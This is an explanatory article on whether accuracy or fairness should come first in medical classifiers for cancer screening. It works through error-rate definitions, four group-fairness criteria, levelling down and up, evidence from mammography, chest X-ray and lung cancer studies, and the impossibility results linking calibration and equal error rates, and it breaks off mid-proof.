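# Accuracy or fairness first in medical classifiers: the choice in cancer screening and other high-stakes diagnosis

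## What is being chosen when accuracy or fairness comes first?

A medical classifier is a computer model that gives each patient a score for a disease, which a chosen cut-off turns into a yes or no. Developers build classifiers to read mammograms and chest X-rays, estimate who will get lung cancer, or tell a malignant ovarian tumour from a benign one. Every classifier misses some sick people and raises false alarms about some healthy ones, often at different rates in different groups of patients. Changing the model to narrow those differences can make it less accurate on average, and the developer then has to decide whether accuracy or fairness comes first.

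Suppose a developer must release one of two models for breast cancer screening. In this invented example, 100,000 women are screened, 80,000 in group 1 and 20,000 in group 2. In each group 1% have cancer, which is 800 women in group 1 and 200 in group 2. Both models wrongly flag 10% of the healthy women in each group. Model A finds 90% of the cancers in group 1 and 70% in group 2, or 860 in all. Model B finds 80% in group 1 and 78% in group 2, or 796 in all. Releasing B instead of A would shrink the gap in detection rates between the groups from 20 percentage points to 2. It would find 16 more cancers in group 2 and miss 80 more in group 1.

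Accuracy-first and fairness-first each describe more than one rule. The rules lead to different choices even in this small example, although accuracy-first seems to mean releasing A and fairness-first releasing B.

### From a scan to a decision

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography system on the mammograms of 115,973 British women. The system computes a cancer score from four standard X-ray views. To turn the score into a decision, someone has to set a threshold, the score above which a patient is flagged for follow-up. If R is the score and t the threshold, the classifier's decision Ŷ is 1 (flag) when R > t and 0 otherwise.

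The threshold is separate from what the model has learned. Kelly and colleagues chose a threshold for each screening service without changing the model. When they ran the system silently at two London services, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks they reset the threshold, and the system flagged 6.7% and 10% over the following weeks. So a developer releases a model together with a threshold, and a gap between groups can come from the model's scores or from where the threshold is set.

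The basic error rates all come from one table of counts. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) examines how many screening mammograms a clinic could safely leave unread by radiologists. It applies Mirai, an open-source model that scores a woman's risk of breast cancer within a year, to 114,229 mammograms from one American centre. "Flagged" here means that a radiologist still reads the mammogram.

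| | Cancer within 12 months | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score above 0.20) | 641 | 28,368 | 29,009 |
| Not flagged | 223 | 84,997 | 85,220 |
| Total | 864 | 113,365 | 114,229 |

Prevalence is the share of people who have the disease: 864 of 114,229, or 0.76%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the classifier flags, here 641 of 864, or 74%. The false negative rate is the share it misses, 223 of 864, or 26%; it always equals one minus sensitivity. The false positive rate is the share of people without the disease whom the classifier flags, 28,368 of 113,365, or 25%. (Many papers give specificity instead, which is one minus the false positive rate.)

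Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At a threshold of 0.05, Mirai would miss 49 cancers instead of 223, but radiologists would have to read another 43,919 mammograms from women without cancer, about 250 for each additional cancer flagged.

Sensitivity also depends on what counts as having the disease. Google's system had a sensitivity of 54% when Kelly and colleagues counted every cancer found within 39 months, and 91% when they counted only those found in the original screening round.

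Two other measures describe the scores before anyone applies a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random diseased patient scores higher than a random healthy one; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches the observed frequency of disease. In a well-calibrated classifier, about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the disease.

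A model can rank patients well by risk and still give inaccurate probabilities. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) examined ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women its AUROC was 0.91, yet there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the order of the patients would stay the same, but even a woman almost certain to have cancer would then fall below any sensible threshold for major surgery. Similarly, if a model ranks patients equally well in two groups but its scores are too low in one of them, a shared threshold will miss more disease in that group.

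### Why plain accuracy misleads in screening

Plain accuracy is the share of all patients, sick and healthy, that a model classifies correctly. If 1% of patients have cancer, a model that flags nobody is right about 99% of them but finds no cancer. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the same example to argue that accuracy is often the wrong property to optimise.

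Mirai's counts show that plain accuracy can rise as fewer cancers are flagged. With a threshold of 0.20, Mirai flags 641 cancers and its decisions are 75.0% accurate. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 increases the cancers flagged to 815 but reduces accuracy to 36.7%. Flagging nobody flags no cancers but is 99.2% accurate. The invented models A and B differ by 64 cancers but by less than 0.1 percentage points in accuracy.

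The trouble is that plain accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. Net benefit, a measure from decision analysis, gives them different weights:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the threshold as a probability. For ADNEX, doctors often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each major operation on a malignant tumour. At that threshold the model correctly flagged 414 malignant tumours, missed 20 and wrongly flagged 164 benign ones, for a net benefit of 0.44. Giving every woman major surgery would have had a net benefit of 0.43. Clinicians whom the ADNEX researchers consulted named thresholds from 5% to 40%, so the weight is a medical judgement on which people differ. Van Calster and colleagues also found that correcting ADNEX's probabilities,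 which had been too low, raised sensitivity and lowered plain accuracy.

Putting accuracy first therefore has to mean preferring the model that predicts best by a measure fit for the purpose, rather than by plain accuracy. Suitable measures include net benefit, AUROC together with calibration, and sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate.

### Four criteria of fairness

Most measures of group fairness compare one of these performance measures across groups. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) counted 63 fairness measures in 42 articles, only 19 of which were designed for health care. Most of the debate is about four criteria. In the formulas below, Y = 1 means that the patient has the disease, Ŷ = 1 means that the classifier flags the patient, and A is the patient's group.

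Equal selection rates, also known as demographic parity, means that the classifier flags the same share of each group:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to this criterion. A classifier can meet it by flagging the right people in one group and the wrong people in the other, as long as it flags the same percentage of each. And when a disease is more common in one group, even a perfect classifier fails it. For example, men have a higher risk of non-small-cell lung cancer than women (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2023, *A translational perspective towards clinical AI fairness*), so a perfect model would flag a higher percentage of men. The criterion still has some use when the recorded diagnoses may be wrong, because it does not depend on them.

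Equal opportunity means equal sensitivity, and so an equal false negative rate:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 2)

Hardt and colleagues were thinking of lending, where people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one. Applied to screening, their standard means that people who have cancer should have the same chance of getting a follow-up test. Model A misses this standard by 20 points and model B by 2.

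Equalized odds adds an equal false positive rate, so that the equation holds for sick and healthy patients alike:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 2), for y = 0 and y = 1

Calibration within groups concerns the score R instead of the decision. Whatever the group, a score of r should mean a risk of r:

Pr(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 1) = Pr(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 2) = r

A risk score is calibrated within groups if it matches the actual rate of disease among the patients who receive it in each group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that without this property, a doctor would have reason to treat two patients with the same score differently because of their group. They also proved that, outside special cases, no calibrated score can give sick patients the same average score in both groups and also do so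 for healthy patients.

The model that flags nobody satisfies three of these four criteria, because its selection rate, sensitivity and false positive rate are zero in every group. Equality between groups doesn't guarantee that a classifier serves any of them well, so a developer always has to combine it with some measure of performance.

A measured gap is also only an estimate, and an unreliable one for small groups. In the British mammography data, the system's sensitivity for women of mixed ethnicity was 4.8 points below the first reader's, but that group had only 21 cancers, so the difference amounts to one cancer. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison needs roughly 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group. Matos and colleagues add that gaps of the same size may have quite different consequences for patients, depending on whether the AUROCs are, for example,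 0.90 and 0.80 or 0.70 and 0.60.

### Two meanings of each priority

Suppose the developer also has a third model, C, which finds 70% of the cancers in each group, again at a false positive rate of 10%. Accuracy-first and fairness-first each split into two rules, and each of the four rules leads to a different release.

| Rule | Release | Found in group 1 (of 800) | Found in group 2 (of 200) | Total found |
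|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first: best overall | A | 720 | 140 | 860 |
| Accuracy-first: best within each group | A for group 1, B for group 2 | 720 | 156 | 876 |
| Fairness-first: smallest gap | C | 560 | 140 | 700 |
| Fairness-first: highest minimum | B | 640 | 156 | 796 |

Ordinary training aims for the model that is best overall. This favours large groups simply because they contribute more cases to the average. One percentage point of sensitivity means eight more cancers detected in group 1 but only two in group 2, so a model can neglect group 2 with little effect on its average. Aiming for the best model within each group gives every group the best prediction available for it, whatever its size. The developer then needs to know each patient's group when the model is in use, and needs enough data from every group, since models fitted to one small group alone tend to do badly.

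A fairness rule that minimizes the gap between groups selects model C, although B finds more cancers in both groups. A rule that maximizes the result for the worse-served group selects B among the single models. *MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark for medical imaging models, uses a version of this second rule, selecting the model with the best AUROC in the worst-served group. Nobody knows in advance how good that group's result could be, so *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) treats the rule as a way to compare candidate models. Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer a fixed minimum, such as a sensitivity that every group must reach.

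*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) shows when choosing the smallest gap between groups and choosing the highest minimum lead to different models. It calls a model Pareto-optimal if no available alternative does better for one group without doing worse for another. Model C is not Pareto-optimal, because model B does better in both groups. When there are two groups and a continuous range of Pareto-optimal models to choose from, the model with the smallest gap also has the highest minimum. With three groups, the two may differ. If one model finds 90%, 80% and 70% of cancers in three groups and another finds 84%, 83% and 68%, the second has a smaller gap but a lower minimum, and it is still Pareto-optimal because it does better for the middle group.

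*Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) gives a short proof that minimizing the worst group's error rate never leaves any group worse off than strict equality would. Under an equal-error model, all groups share one error rate. The model with the lowest possible worst-group error cannot have a worst-group error above that rate, because the equal-error model would then have a lower one. Its other groups have errors no higher than its worst group's, so every group does at least as well as under equality.

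Much of the disagreement over accuracy and fairness comes from confusing these rules. A critic who warns that fairness will lead to deaths may be thinking of model C, while the defender is arguing for B. Someone who defends accuracy may mean the best prediction for every patient, while the person replying is criticizing models that serve the majority. If the developer can use A for group 1 and B for group 2, three of the four rules can lead to that combination, because it finds the most cancers, is the best available option for each group, and has a minimum as high as B's. The smallest-gap rule still favors C, because the combination leaves the groups 12 points apart.

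### Levelling down and levelling up

Switching from A to C levels down, closing the gap by making the better-served group worse off. Group 1 loses 160 cancer diagnoses and group 2 gains none. Levelling up closes a gap by improving results for the worse-served group without harming the others, as the developer does by keeping A for group 1 and switching group 2 to B. Releasing B to everyone helps group 2 but harms group 1. The developer can avoid that harm only if it can treat the groups separately.

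Mittelstadt and colleagues use an imaginary lung cancer model to show how levelling down happens. The model has lower sensitivity for Black patients than for white patients. The developer first moves some Black patients from low risk to high risk, choosing those the model classified with least confidence. This finds more cancers but causes more false alarms. At some point, further changes of this kind would reduce accuracy too much, and a gap in sensitivity remains. The developer can still close the gap by moving some white patients from high risk to low risk, but this does not help Black patients. Software that maximises accuracy under an equality constraint tends to make both changes, because reclassifying the uncertain cases in either group reduces accuracy the least.

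Levelling up also has drawbacks, often for the group it is meant to help. Lowering the threshold for group 2 will always raise sensitivity there, but more healthy women in that group will have unnecessary tests, which the clinic has to pay for. Mittelstadt and colleagues openly accept this and propose deliberately generating more false positives for disadvantaged groups and funding the extra follow-up. To find more cancers in group 2 at the same false positive rate, the developer needs scores that better separate sick from healthy women in that group, which usually requires more or better data from it.

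## Who is missed, and what does a missed diagnosis cost them?

Researchers have looked for performance gaps between patient groups in chest X-ray models, lung cancer risk models and mammography systems. Some had large gaps and others had no detectable gaps, and the groups served worst differed by task. The harm also depends on what happens to a patient after a wrong result, which error rates do not measure.

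### Chest X-rays

Much of the concern about unequal missed diagnoses goes back to a 2021 study of chest X-rays, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network on three public American collections, separately and then together, with 707,626 images in all. The network learned to predict a list of conditions and "no finding", which means the X-ray shows none of them. The researchers counted a patient as underdiagnosed when the network predicted "no finding" but the patient's record listed a disease. They used the same threshold for every patient.

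Only the collection from a Boston hospital recorded race and insurance. There the network underdiagnosed women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and people on Medicaid (public insurance for Americans with low incomes) more often than other patients. The rate was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, were underdiagnosed more often than white women. The same groups had fewer false alarms. If the network had only been less accurate for them, it would have produced more missed diagnoses and more false alarms, so the researchers concluded that it was biased towards labelling these patients healthy. In the collection from the National Institutes of Health, men and people over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates, though only 37 of the test images from the over-80s had the "no finding" label.

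Using one threshold for everyone can make a classifier miss more disease in some groups than in others. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, pointed out that clear X-rays are more common among younger people. In the Stanford dataset, 21% of Black women under 40 had no finding, compared with 9% of those over 40. For white women, the figures were 15% and 7%. A network that has learned this pattern gives young women higher "no finding" scores, so a single threshold clears more of them, whether they are sick or healthy. A developer could correct this by moving the threshold. Bernhardt and colleagues argued that the original underdiagnosis study could not separate this cause from biased labels, which would affect the test data as well as the training data. They did not argue that the networks were fair.

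A sick patient whom the network moves to the back of the queue waits longer, whatever caused the error. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues therefore want equal underdiagnosis rates even where a disease is rarer in one group. But in their own data, women with a "no finding" result were less likely to be ill than men with the same result, and younger people less likely than older ones, because fewer of them were ill to begin with. A doctor could therefore trust the result more for a young woman, even though a young woman who was sick was more likely to get it wrongly.

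Newer models have not removed the problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero, which learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports rather than from disease labels. On 666 Stanford X-rays, it detected several conditions at least as well as three radiologists, with an AUROC of 0.94 for fluid around the lungs, but its gaps in missed disease by sex, age and race were wider than theirs. Radiologists had labelled this test set by hand, so errors in automatic labelling cannot explain the result. However, the set is small. Black patients account for about 5% of the whole Stanford collection, which would mean roughly 36 images here.

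Yang and colleagues also tested the model for 48 findings on 39,053 X-rays from a Spanish hospital. The share of cases it missed differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women for 31 findings, and by more than 20 points between adults under 40 and those over 80 for 45 findings. Some of these gaps matter little to patients. The widest, 100 points, was for a breathing tube in the neck, which clinicians can see without a model. The widest gap between the sexes, 24 points, was for multiple nodules, which can be a sign of cancer, but that figure is based on 102 images.

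### Lung cancer

Lung cancer screening uses classifiers to decide who should have a scan. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, recommends low-dose CT scans from age 50 for people with at least 20 pack-years of smoking (such as a pack a day for 20 years), unless they quit smoking long ago. A risk model replaces these cut-offs with an estimated probability of lung cancer.

*Performance of Lung Cancer Risk Prediction Models* (Feng, Guida and colleagues, June 2026) compared 16 such models in 641,830 Americans aged 50 to 80 who had smoked. About 91% were white, 39,872 were Black, 9,781 were Hispanic and 6,390 were Asian. *Lung cancer screening models show variable performance across populations* (Wong, 2026) reports that all 16 models underestimated the risk of Black participants, and most underestimated that of white participants too. The error was especially large for Black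 participants, for whom 11 of the models predicted fewer than 75 cancers for every 100 that occurred. If a model underestimates every Black person's risk by that much, a Black smoker with a true risk of 2% gets a score below 1.5%. A screening programme with a threshold of 1.5% would turn this person away but scan a white smoker with the same true risk and an accurate score.

Fifteen of the 16 models also ranked Black participants by risk less accurately than white participants, and 13 were least accurate for Asian participants. *Performance of lung cancer risk prediction models* (2026), a study led by the World Health Organization's cancer research agency (IARC), notes that the models' developers had relied mainly on data from white people. ALARM, a model developed with data from a Chinese population, ranked Asian participants better than any Western model did, which supports the view that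 the choice of data explains the differences in accuracy.

A model can underestimate risk most in one group but miss the largest share of cancers in another. Feng and colleagues set each model's threshold to select as many people as the Task Force criteria, 38% of the cohort. At those thresholds, the models generally had lower sensitivity in Asian and Hispanic participants than in Black and white ones, according to Epocrates' *Lung cancer risk models beat USPSTF criteria* (2026), a summary for clinicians. This can happen even when the scores are perfectly accurate, because if a group's average risk is lower, most of its cancers may occur in people below the threshold.

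All 16 models were more efficient than the Task Force criteria, meaning that fewer people qualify for screening per lung cancer case, and all of them narrowed the differences in efficiency between groups. With PLCOm2012, the most efficient model, about 37 people qualify for each case, compared with 55 under the Task Force criteria. But no model could do best on eligibility, sensitivity and efficiency together while also narrowing the gaps between groups. Feng and colleagues put efficiency first, but according to Epocrates, someone who put equal sensitivity first would choose a different model.

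In *Addressing algorithmic bias in lung cancer screening eligibility*, Blume and Aldrich tested eight existing strategies for deciding who qualifies for screening, some of them simple rules and some risk models. They used data on 52,667 Americans with a smoking history, most of whom were Black. Over 15 years, 1,689 of the participants developed lung cancer. Depending on the strategy, 46% to 73% of the Black participants who developed it would have qualified for screening, compared with 72% to 80% of the white participants. The worst strategy for each group would therefore have left out 54% of the Black participants who developed lung cancer and 28% of the white participants who did.

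One reason is that Black Americans develop lung cancer at younger ages and after less intense smoking, as the pulmonologist Julia Barta told The ASCO Post. A formula that gives great weight to age and heavy smoking will score them too low. *Association of Race With Lung Cancer Risk*, a study of people who had come for screening at one American centre, found that white patients with cancer tended to have high PLCOm2012 scores, while African American patients with cancer were mostly in the lower half of the risk range.

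Screening criteria based on smoking exclude people who have never smoked, who make up as many as 20% of Americans with lung cancer, according to *The Face of Lung Cancer Has Changed, but Screening, Care Have Gaps* (Caffrey, 2026). *Personal and Family History of Cancer and Primary Lung Cancer Prevalence* (Velotta, 2026) compared never-smoking women in a large Californian health system. After adjustment, lung cancer was 3.4 times as common in Chinese American women as in white women of the same age, 2.7 times as common in Filipino women and 1.9 times as common in Korean women. In women from other Asian backgrounds, it was about a third as common as in white women, so a single "Asian" category would hide these differences. The ratios are not enough to decide whether to screen, because lung cancer is rare in people who never smoked. Even a threefold risk could mean many needless scans for each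 cancer found.

Better models may already exist. AJMC's *Lung Cancer Risk Models Are Multiplying Faster Than They Can Be Validated* (2026) describes a review of 91 new models for lung screening and lung nodules, but few had been tested on outside data or checked for calibration. Without those checks, nobody can know how the models perform in each group.

### Breast cancer

The evidence on mammography is more reassuring, although it is limited for small groups. Kelly and colleagues compared Google's system with the first human reader by age, deprivation, ethnicity and breast density, and found no notable differences. In the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods, the system's sensitivity was 7 percentage points higher than the reader's, but the confidence interval ran from 10 points lower to 24 points higher, so a serious loss remains possible. The study also measured the system only against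 the reader within each group, so it would show no difference if both missed the same cancers.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomised 105,934 women to have their mammograms read by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the score, and marked suspicious areas, according to Lund University. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both arms, HealthDay reports.

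Mammography works poorly for women with extremely dense breasts, because dense tissue can hide a tumour. Sensitivity in this group was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). This was still below the trial average, but the gap narrowed from 13.8 percentage points to 9.4 while sensitivity rose at every level of density. This levelling up came from better detection, without any fairness constraint. The estimate is rough because only a small share of women have extremely dense breasts.

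The trial's planned analyses break sensitivity down by age, breast density and cancer type, but not by ethnicity or income. Even a trial of this size could provide little evidence about small minorities. Its main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screen and before the next one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 cases. At those rates, a minority that made up 5% of the women would contribute four or five cases to each arm.

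The same difficulty is worse in smaller studies. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* reports no significant differences by age, race or density, but it covers only 202 patients. Some gaps may also depend more on the clinic than on the patient. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) examined one system on three types of machine in a Swiss screening programme, with 130 cancers in total. If performance depends on the machine, the quality of a woman's reading may depend on where she lives.

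### What happens after a missed cancer

After a false negative, a woman may take a new lump less seriously because her last screen was clear. Her next invitation may be years away, because the UK screens every three years and other wealthy countries every two, as Roadevin and Hill (2025) note in *AI Interventions in Cancer Screening*. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that calling a sick patient healthy can be worse than giving the wrong diagnosis. A patient with the wrong diagnosis is still in care, where a clinician can notice the mistake. In their chest X-ray data, the sick patients the network missed were more likely than other sick patients to have a lung lesion, and some lung lesions are cancers.

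The harm from a classifier's miss also depends on whether a person looks at the image. In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a Norwegian proposal to send only high-risk examinations to a radiologist. In a retrospective test on 30,724 examinations, this would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. The women with those cancers would have received a normal result without a radiologist reading their mammograms.

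By the time a missed cancer causes symptoms, it has often grown. Later cancers are harder and more expensive to treat, and fewer patients survive them. In MASAI, 38 of about 82 interval cancers with AI and 48 of about 93 without it had reached stage T2 or beyond, which usually means a tumour more than 2 centimetres across. Some of these interval cancers were not misses, because they became visible only after the screen. Roadevin and Hill cite figures for British women in which screening found 84% of non-invasive breast cancers, while 87% of cancers that had already spread were found outside screening. This contrast makes screening look somewhat better than it is, since non-invasive cancers seldom cause symptoms and so are rarely found any other way.

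Death rates are a better guide to the harm a missed diagnosis does. Low-dose CT screening cut lung cancer deaths by more than 20% in the main trials, according to *Risk Model–Based Lung Cancer Screening and Racial and Ethnic Disparities*. For breast screening, Roadevin and Hill cite a 38% reduction in deaths among women who attend. That estimate comes from a study comparing women who chose to attend with women who did not, and other differences between them may account for part of the reduction.

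These figures allow a rough estimate of how unequal sensitivity affects lung cancer deaths. Suppose that screening prevents a fifth of lung cancer deaths among the people screened, that everyone who qualifies attends, and that a strategy selects the same share of fatal cancers as of all cancers. A strategy with 46% sensitivity, the lowest that Blume and Aldrich found for Black participants, would then prevent about 9 of every 100 lung cancer deaths in a group. One with 72% sensitivity, the lowest they found for white participants, would prevent about 14.

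A missed cancer can also do more harm in one group than in another. Suppose the same classifier overlooks cancer in two women. One has a regular doctor, reports a lump within months and starts treatment soon afterwards. The other has no regular doctor and waits a year for a diagnosis, then waits again for surgery. Under equal opportunity, each woman counts as one false negative. Access to care does differ between groups. Black Americans with lung cancer are less likely to get an early diagnosis or surgery, according to The ASCO Post. Long waits for treatment add to the harm for everyone diagnosed late. In the first half of 2024, 65.9% of cancer patients in England started treatment within 62 days of an urgent referral, against a target of 85%. So a classifier with equal false negative rates can still do unequal harm, and a small gap in those rates can matter a lot if the group with the higher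 rate also gets poorer care.

### False alarms and overdiagnosis

After a false positive, a healthy woman returns for more images and sometimes a biopsy, and is anxious while she waits. Even a low false positive rate affects many women, because so few of those screened have cancer. MASAI's specificity of 98.5% means 15 false positives per 1,000 healthy women, or about 790 in each arm. The trial's sensitivity and interval cancer rates imply that AI-supported screening found about 340 cancers, so more than two healthy women were called back for each woman whose cancer was found.

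Overdiagnosis is a separate harm, in which screening finds a real cancer that would never have troubled the patient, who then has unnecessary treatment. Doctors can rarely tell which cancers these are. By the same calculation, standard reading found about 260 cancers, nearly 80 fewer than reading with AI. Yet the AI arm had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that could be due to chance. The other extra cancers all count towards sensitivity, but they probably include some that later screens would have found, perhaps at a worse stage, and some that might never have caused symptoms.

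Healthy people in some groups get more false alarms than healthy people in others. Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (*Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm*, 2024) ran a commercial mammography system on images from 4,855 American women who stayed free of breast cancer for two years, so every flag was a false alarm. The system was ProFound AI 3.0, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study of Mammography AI Software Notes 50 Percent Higher Likelihood*. The table gives the odds of a false alarm on the system's score for whether cancer is present now.

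| Group | Compared with | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | White women | 1.5 (1.2 to 1.8) |
| Asian women | White women | 0.7 (0.5 to 0.9) |
| Aged 71 to 80 | Aged 51 to 60 | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.5) |
| Aged 41 to 50 | Aged 51 to 60 | 0.6 (0.5 to 0.7) |

With an odds ratio of 1.5, the chance is a little less than 50% higher. If the system wrongly flagged 10% of white women, it would wrongly flag about 14% of Black women and 7% of Asian women. The system also scores each woman's risk of cancer over the following year. The odds of a false alarm on that score were 3.5 times as high for women aged 61 to 70 as for those aged 51 to 60, and 2.8 times as high for women with extremely dense breasts as for those with fatty breasts.

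Nguyen and colleagues included no women with cancer, so their results cannot show whose cancers are missed. A system that gives Black women higher scores whether or not they have cancer would raise more false alarms among them but miss fewer of their cancers, the reverse of the chest X-ray pattern. A system that is worse at telling Black women with cancer from those without it could raise more false alarms and also miss more cancers. These two problems need different remedies, and false alarms alone are not enough to tell which one is present.

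A similar difference appears in ordinary clinical use. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers women with previous breast surgery or a marker clip from an earlier biopsy. Its counts imply that, among women without cancer who had a clip but no surgery, the tool gave a high-risk score to 6.1% of white women and 9.8% of other women. Among those who had had surgery, the figures were 6.5% and 8.6%. Women with false alarms were also older on average, and the counts do not separate the effects of age and race.

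Setting a threshold using an unrepresentative group of patients can more than double the false positive rate. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, researchers set thresholds for three systems using only women aged 40 to 49 and then applied them to women of all ages. False positive rates rose by 130% to 232%, while cancer detection rose by 19% to 36%.

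Trying to miss fewer people in an underserved group can also give that group more false alarms. When Blume and Aldrich replaced pack-years with years of smoking, the gap in sensitivity between Black and white participants narrowed. But 71% of the Black participants who did not develop lung cancer would then have qualified for scans, compared with 61% of the white participants. A recall is harder on someone who loses a day's pay or has to travel far for it, and a correct flag doesn't help a patient who never gets the next test.

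### People who never attend

The mammography sensitivities given above describe only women who attended screening. Roadevin and Hill argue that spending on AI to read mammograms doesn't help women who never have one. Their case concerns breast screening in the UK, where attendance fell from 74.9% in 2018 to 66.4% in 2023. Women who don't attend tend to be diagnosed later, so they have the most to gain from screening. A review of 66 studies linked non-attendance to low income, immigrant status and renting instead of owning a home, which suggests it isn't simply a personal choice. Another review found that all ten of the interventions it examined raised attendance, but the National Health Service (NHS) has not adopted them nationally.

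Because the NHS has a limited budget, paying for AI means giving up something else. Roadevin and Hill suspect that non-attenders will bear much of the loss because they tend to be poorer and to need more care. They suggest that for each year of healthy life gained by women who attend, other NHS patients may lose about two. They also expect AI to increase demand for screening, because women diagnosed with breast cancer are then screened every year instead of every three. They conclude that new screening AI should at least pay for itself, and preferably save money that the NHS can spend on reaching non-attenders. If the NHS buys AI that costs more than it saves, they want the NHS to publish who gains and who loses.

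Attendance matters so much because the share of all breast cancers that a programme finds is roughly attendance multiplied by sensitivity. The table combines the British attendance figures with the sensitivities from MASAI, assuming that cancer is equally common and equally easy to detect in women who attend and women who don't.

| | Attendance 66.4% | Attendance 74.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reading (sensitivity 73.8%) | 49% of cancers found | 55% of cancers found |
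| Reading with AI (sensitivity 80.5%) | 53% of cancers found | 60% of cancers found |

On these assumptions, returning to 2018 attendance levels would find more cancers than adding AI, and doing both would find the most. The losses from missed screening are larger for lung cancer, because only about a quarter of eligible Americans have been screened (Stempniak, 2026, *Nearly 25% of eligible Americans now screened for lung cancer*). At that rate, the earlier estimates of 9 and 14 deaths prevented per 100 would fall to about 2 and 4.

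Roadevin and Hill's argument is weaker when they blame AI for the neglect of non-attenders. Attendance fell during the pandemic, and they infer from its slow recovery that new money went to AI instead of outreach, but they don't identify an outreach programme that lost its funding. Refusing to buy AI would not bring anyone in for screening unless the NHS spent the money on attendance, and it would leave some cancers undetected in women who do attend, including poor women. AI may also meet their condition. They accept that it could take over work from scarce staff, though they say only a formal evaluation can establish whether it saves money overall. They are also open to AI that could raise attendance by sending reminders or helping people find a convenient appointment, but they want the NHS to compare its costs and benefits with those of other ways to reach the same people.

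## When does making a classifier fairer cost accuracy?

Closing a gap in missed diagnoses between patient groups can leave accuracy unchanged, or it can cause many more missed cancers or false alarms. Part of the conflict between fairness and accuracy is mathematical and unavoidable, but developers can change the badly placed thresholds or faulty data that cause the rest.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

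The best-known results came from a dispute about criminal justice. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and with rates that far apart no imperfect score could have satisfied both sides.

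The proof uses the positive predictive value (PPV), which in medicine is the share of flagged people who have the disease. Writing p for prevalence, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation comes from counting people. Among n people, np are sick, and the classifier flags np × (1 − FNR) of those. For each sick person it flags, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV healthy people. Dividing the number of flagged healthy people by the total number of healthy people, n(1 − p), gives the false positive rate. For the mammograms that Mirai scored, a prevalence of 0.76%, a PPV of 2.2% and a sensitivity of 74% reproduce the false positive rate of 25%.

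Suppose that 2% of one group and 1% of another have a disease, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a PPV of 10% in both. By the equation, the false positive rate must then be 14.7% in the first group and 7.3% in the second. If a developer instead sets both false positive rates to 10% and keeps sensitivity at 80%, the PPVs can no longer be equal, because 14% of the people flagged in the first group would have the disease, compared with 7.5% in the second.

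When a model has the same sensitivity and PPV in two groups, the difference in its false positive rates grows with the difference in prevalence. Among women who had never smoked, lung cancer was 3.4 times as common in Chinese American women as in white women, so such a model would have to flag healthy Chinese American women about 3.4 times as often as healthy white women.

Equal PPV is close to calibration but not identical to it. A score can be calibrated in two groups and still have a different PPV in each, because the flagged patients in one group may lie further above the threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues covered calibration itself, and the core of their proof is short. Let x be the average score of healthy people and y the average score of sick people. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of sick people in it, so the average score equals the prevalence:

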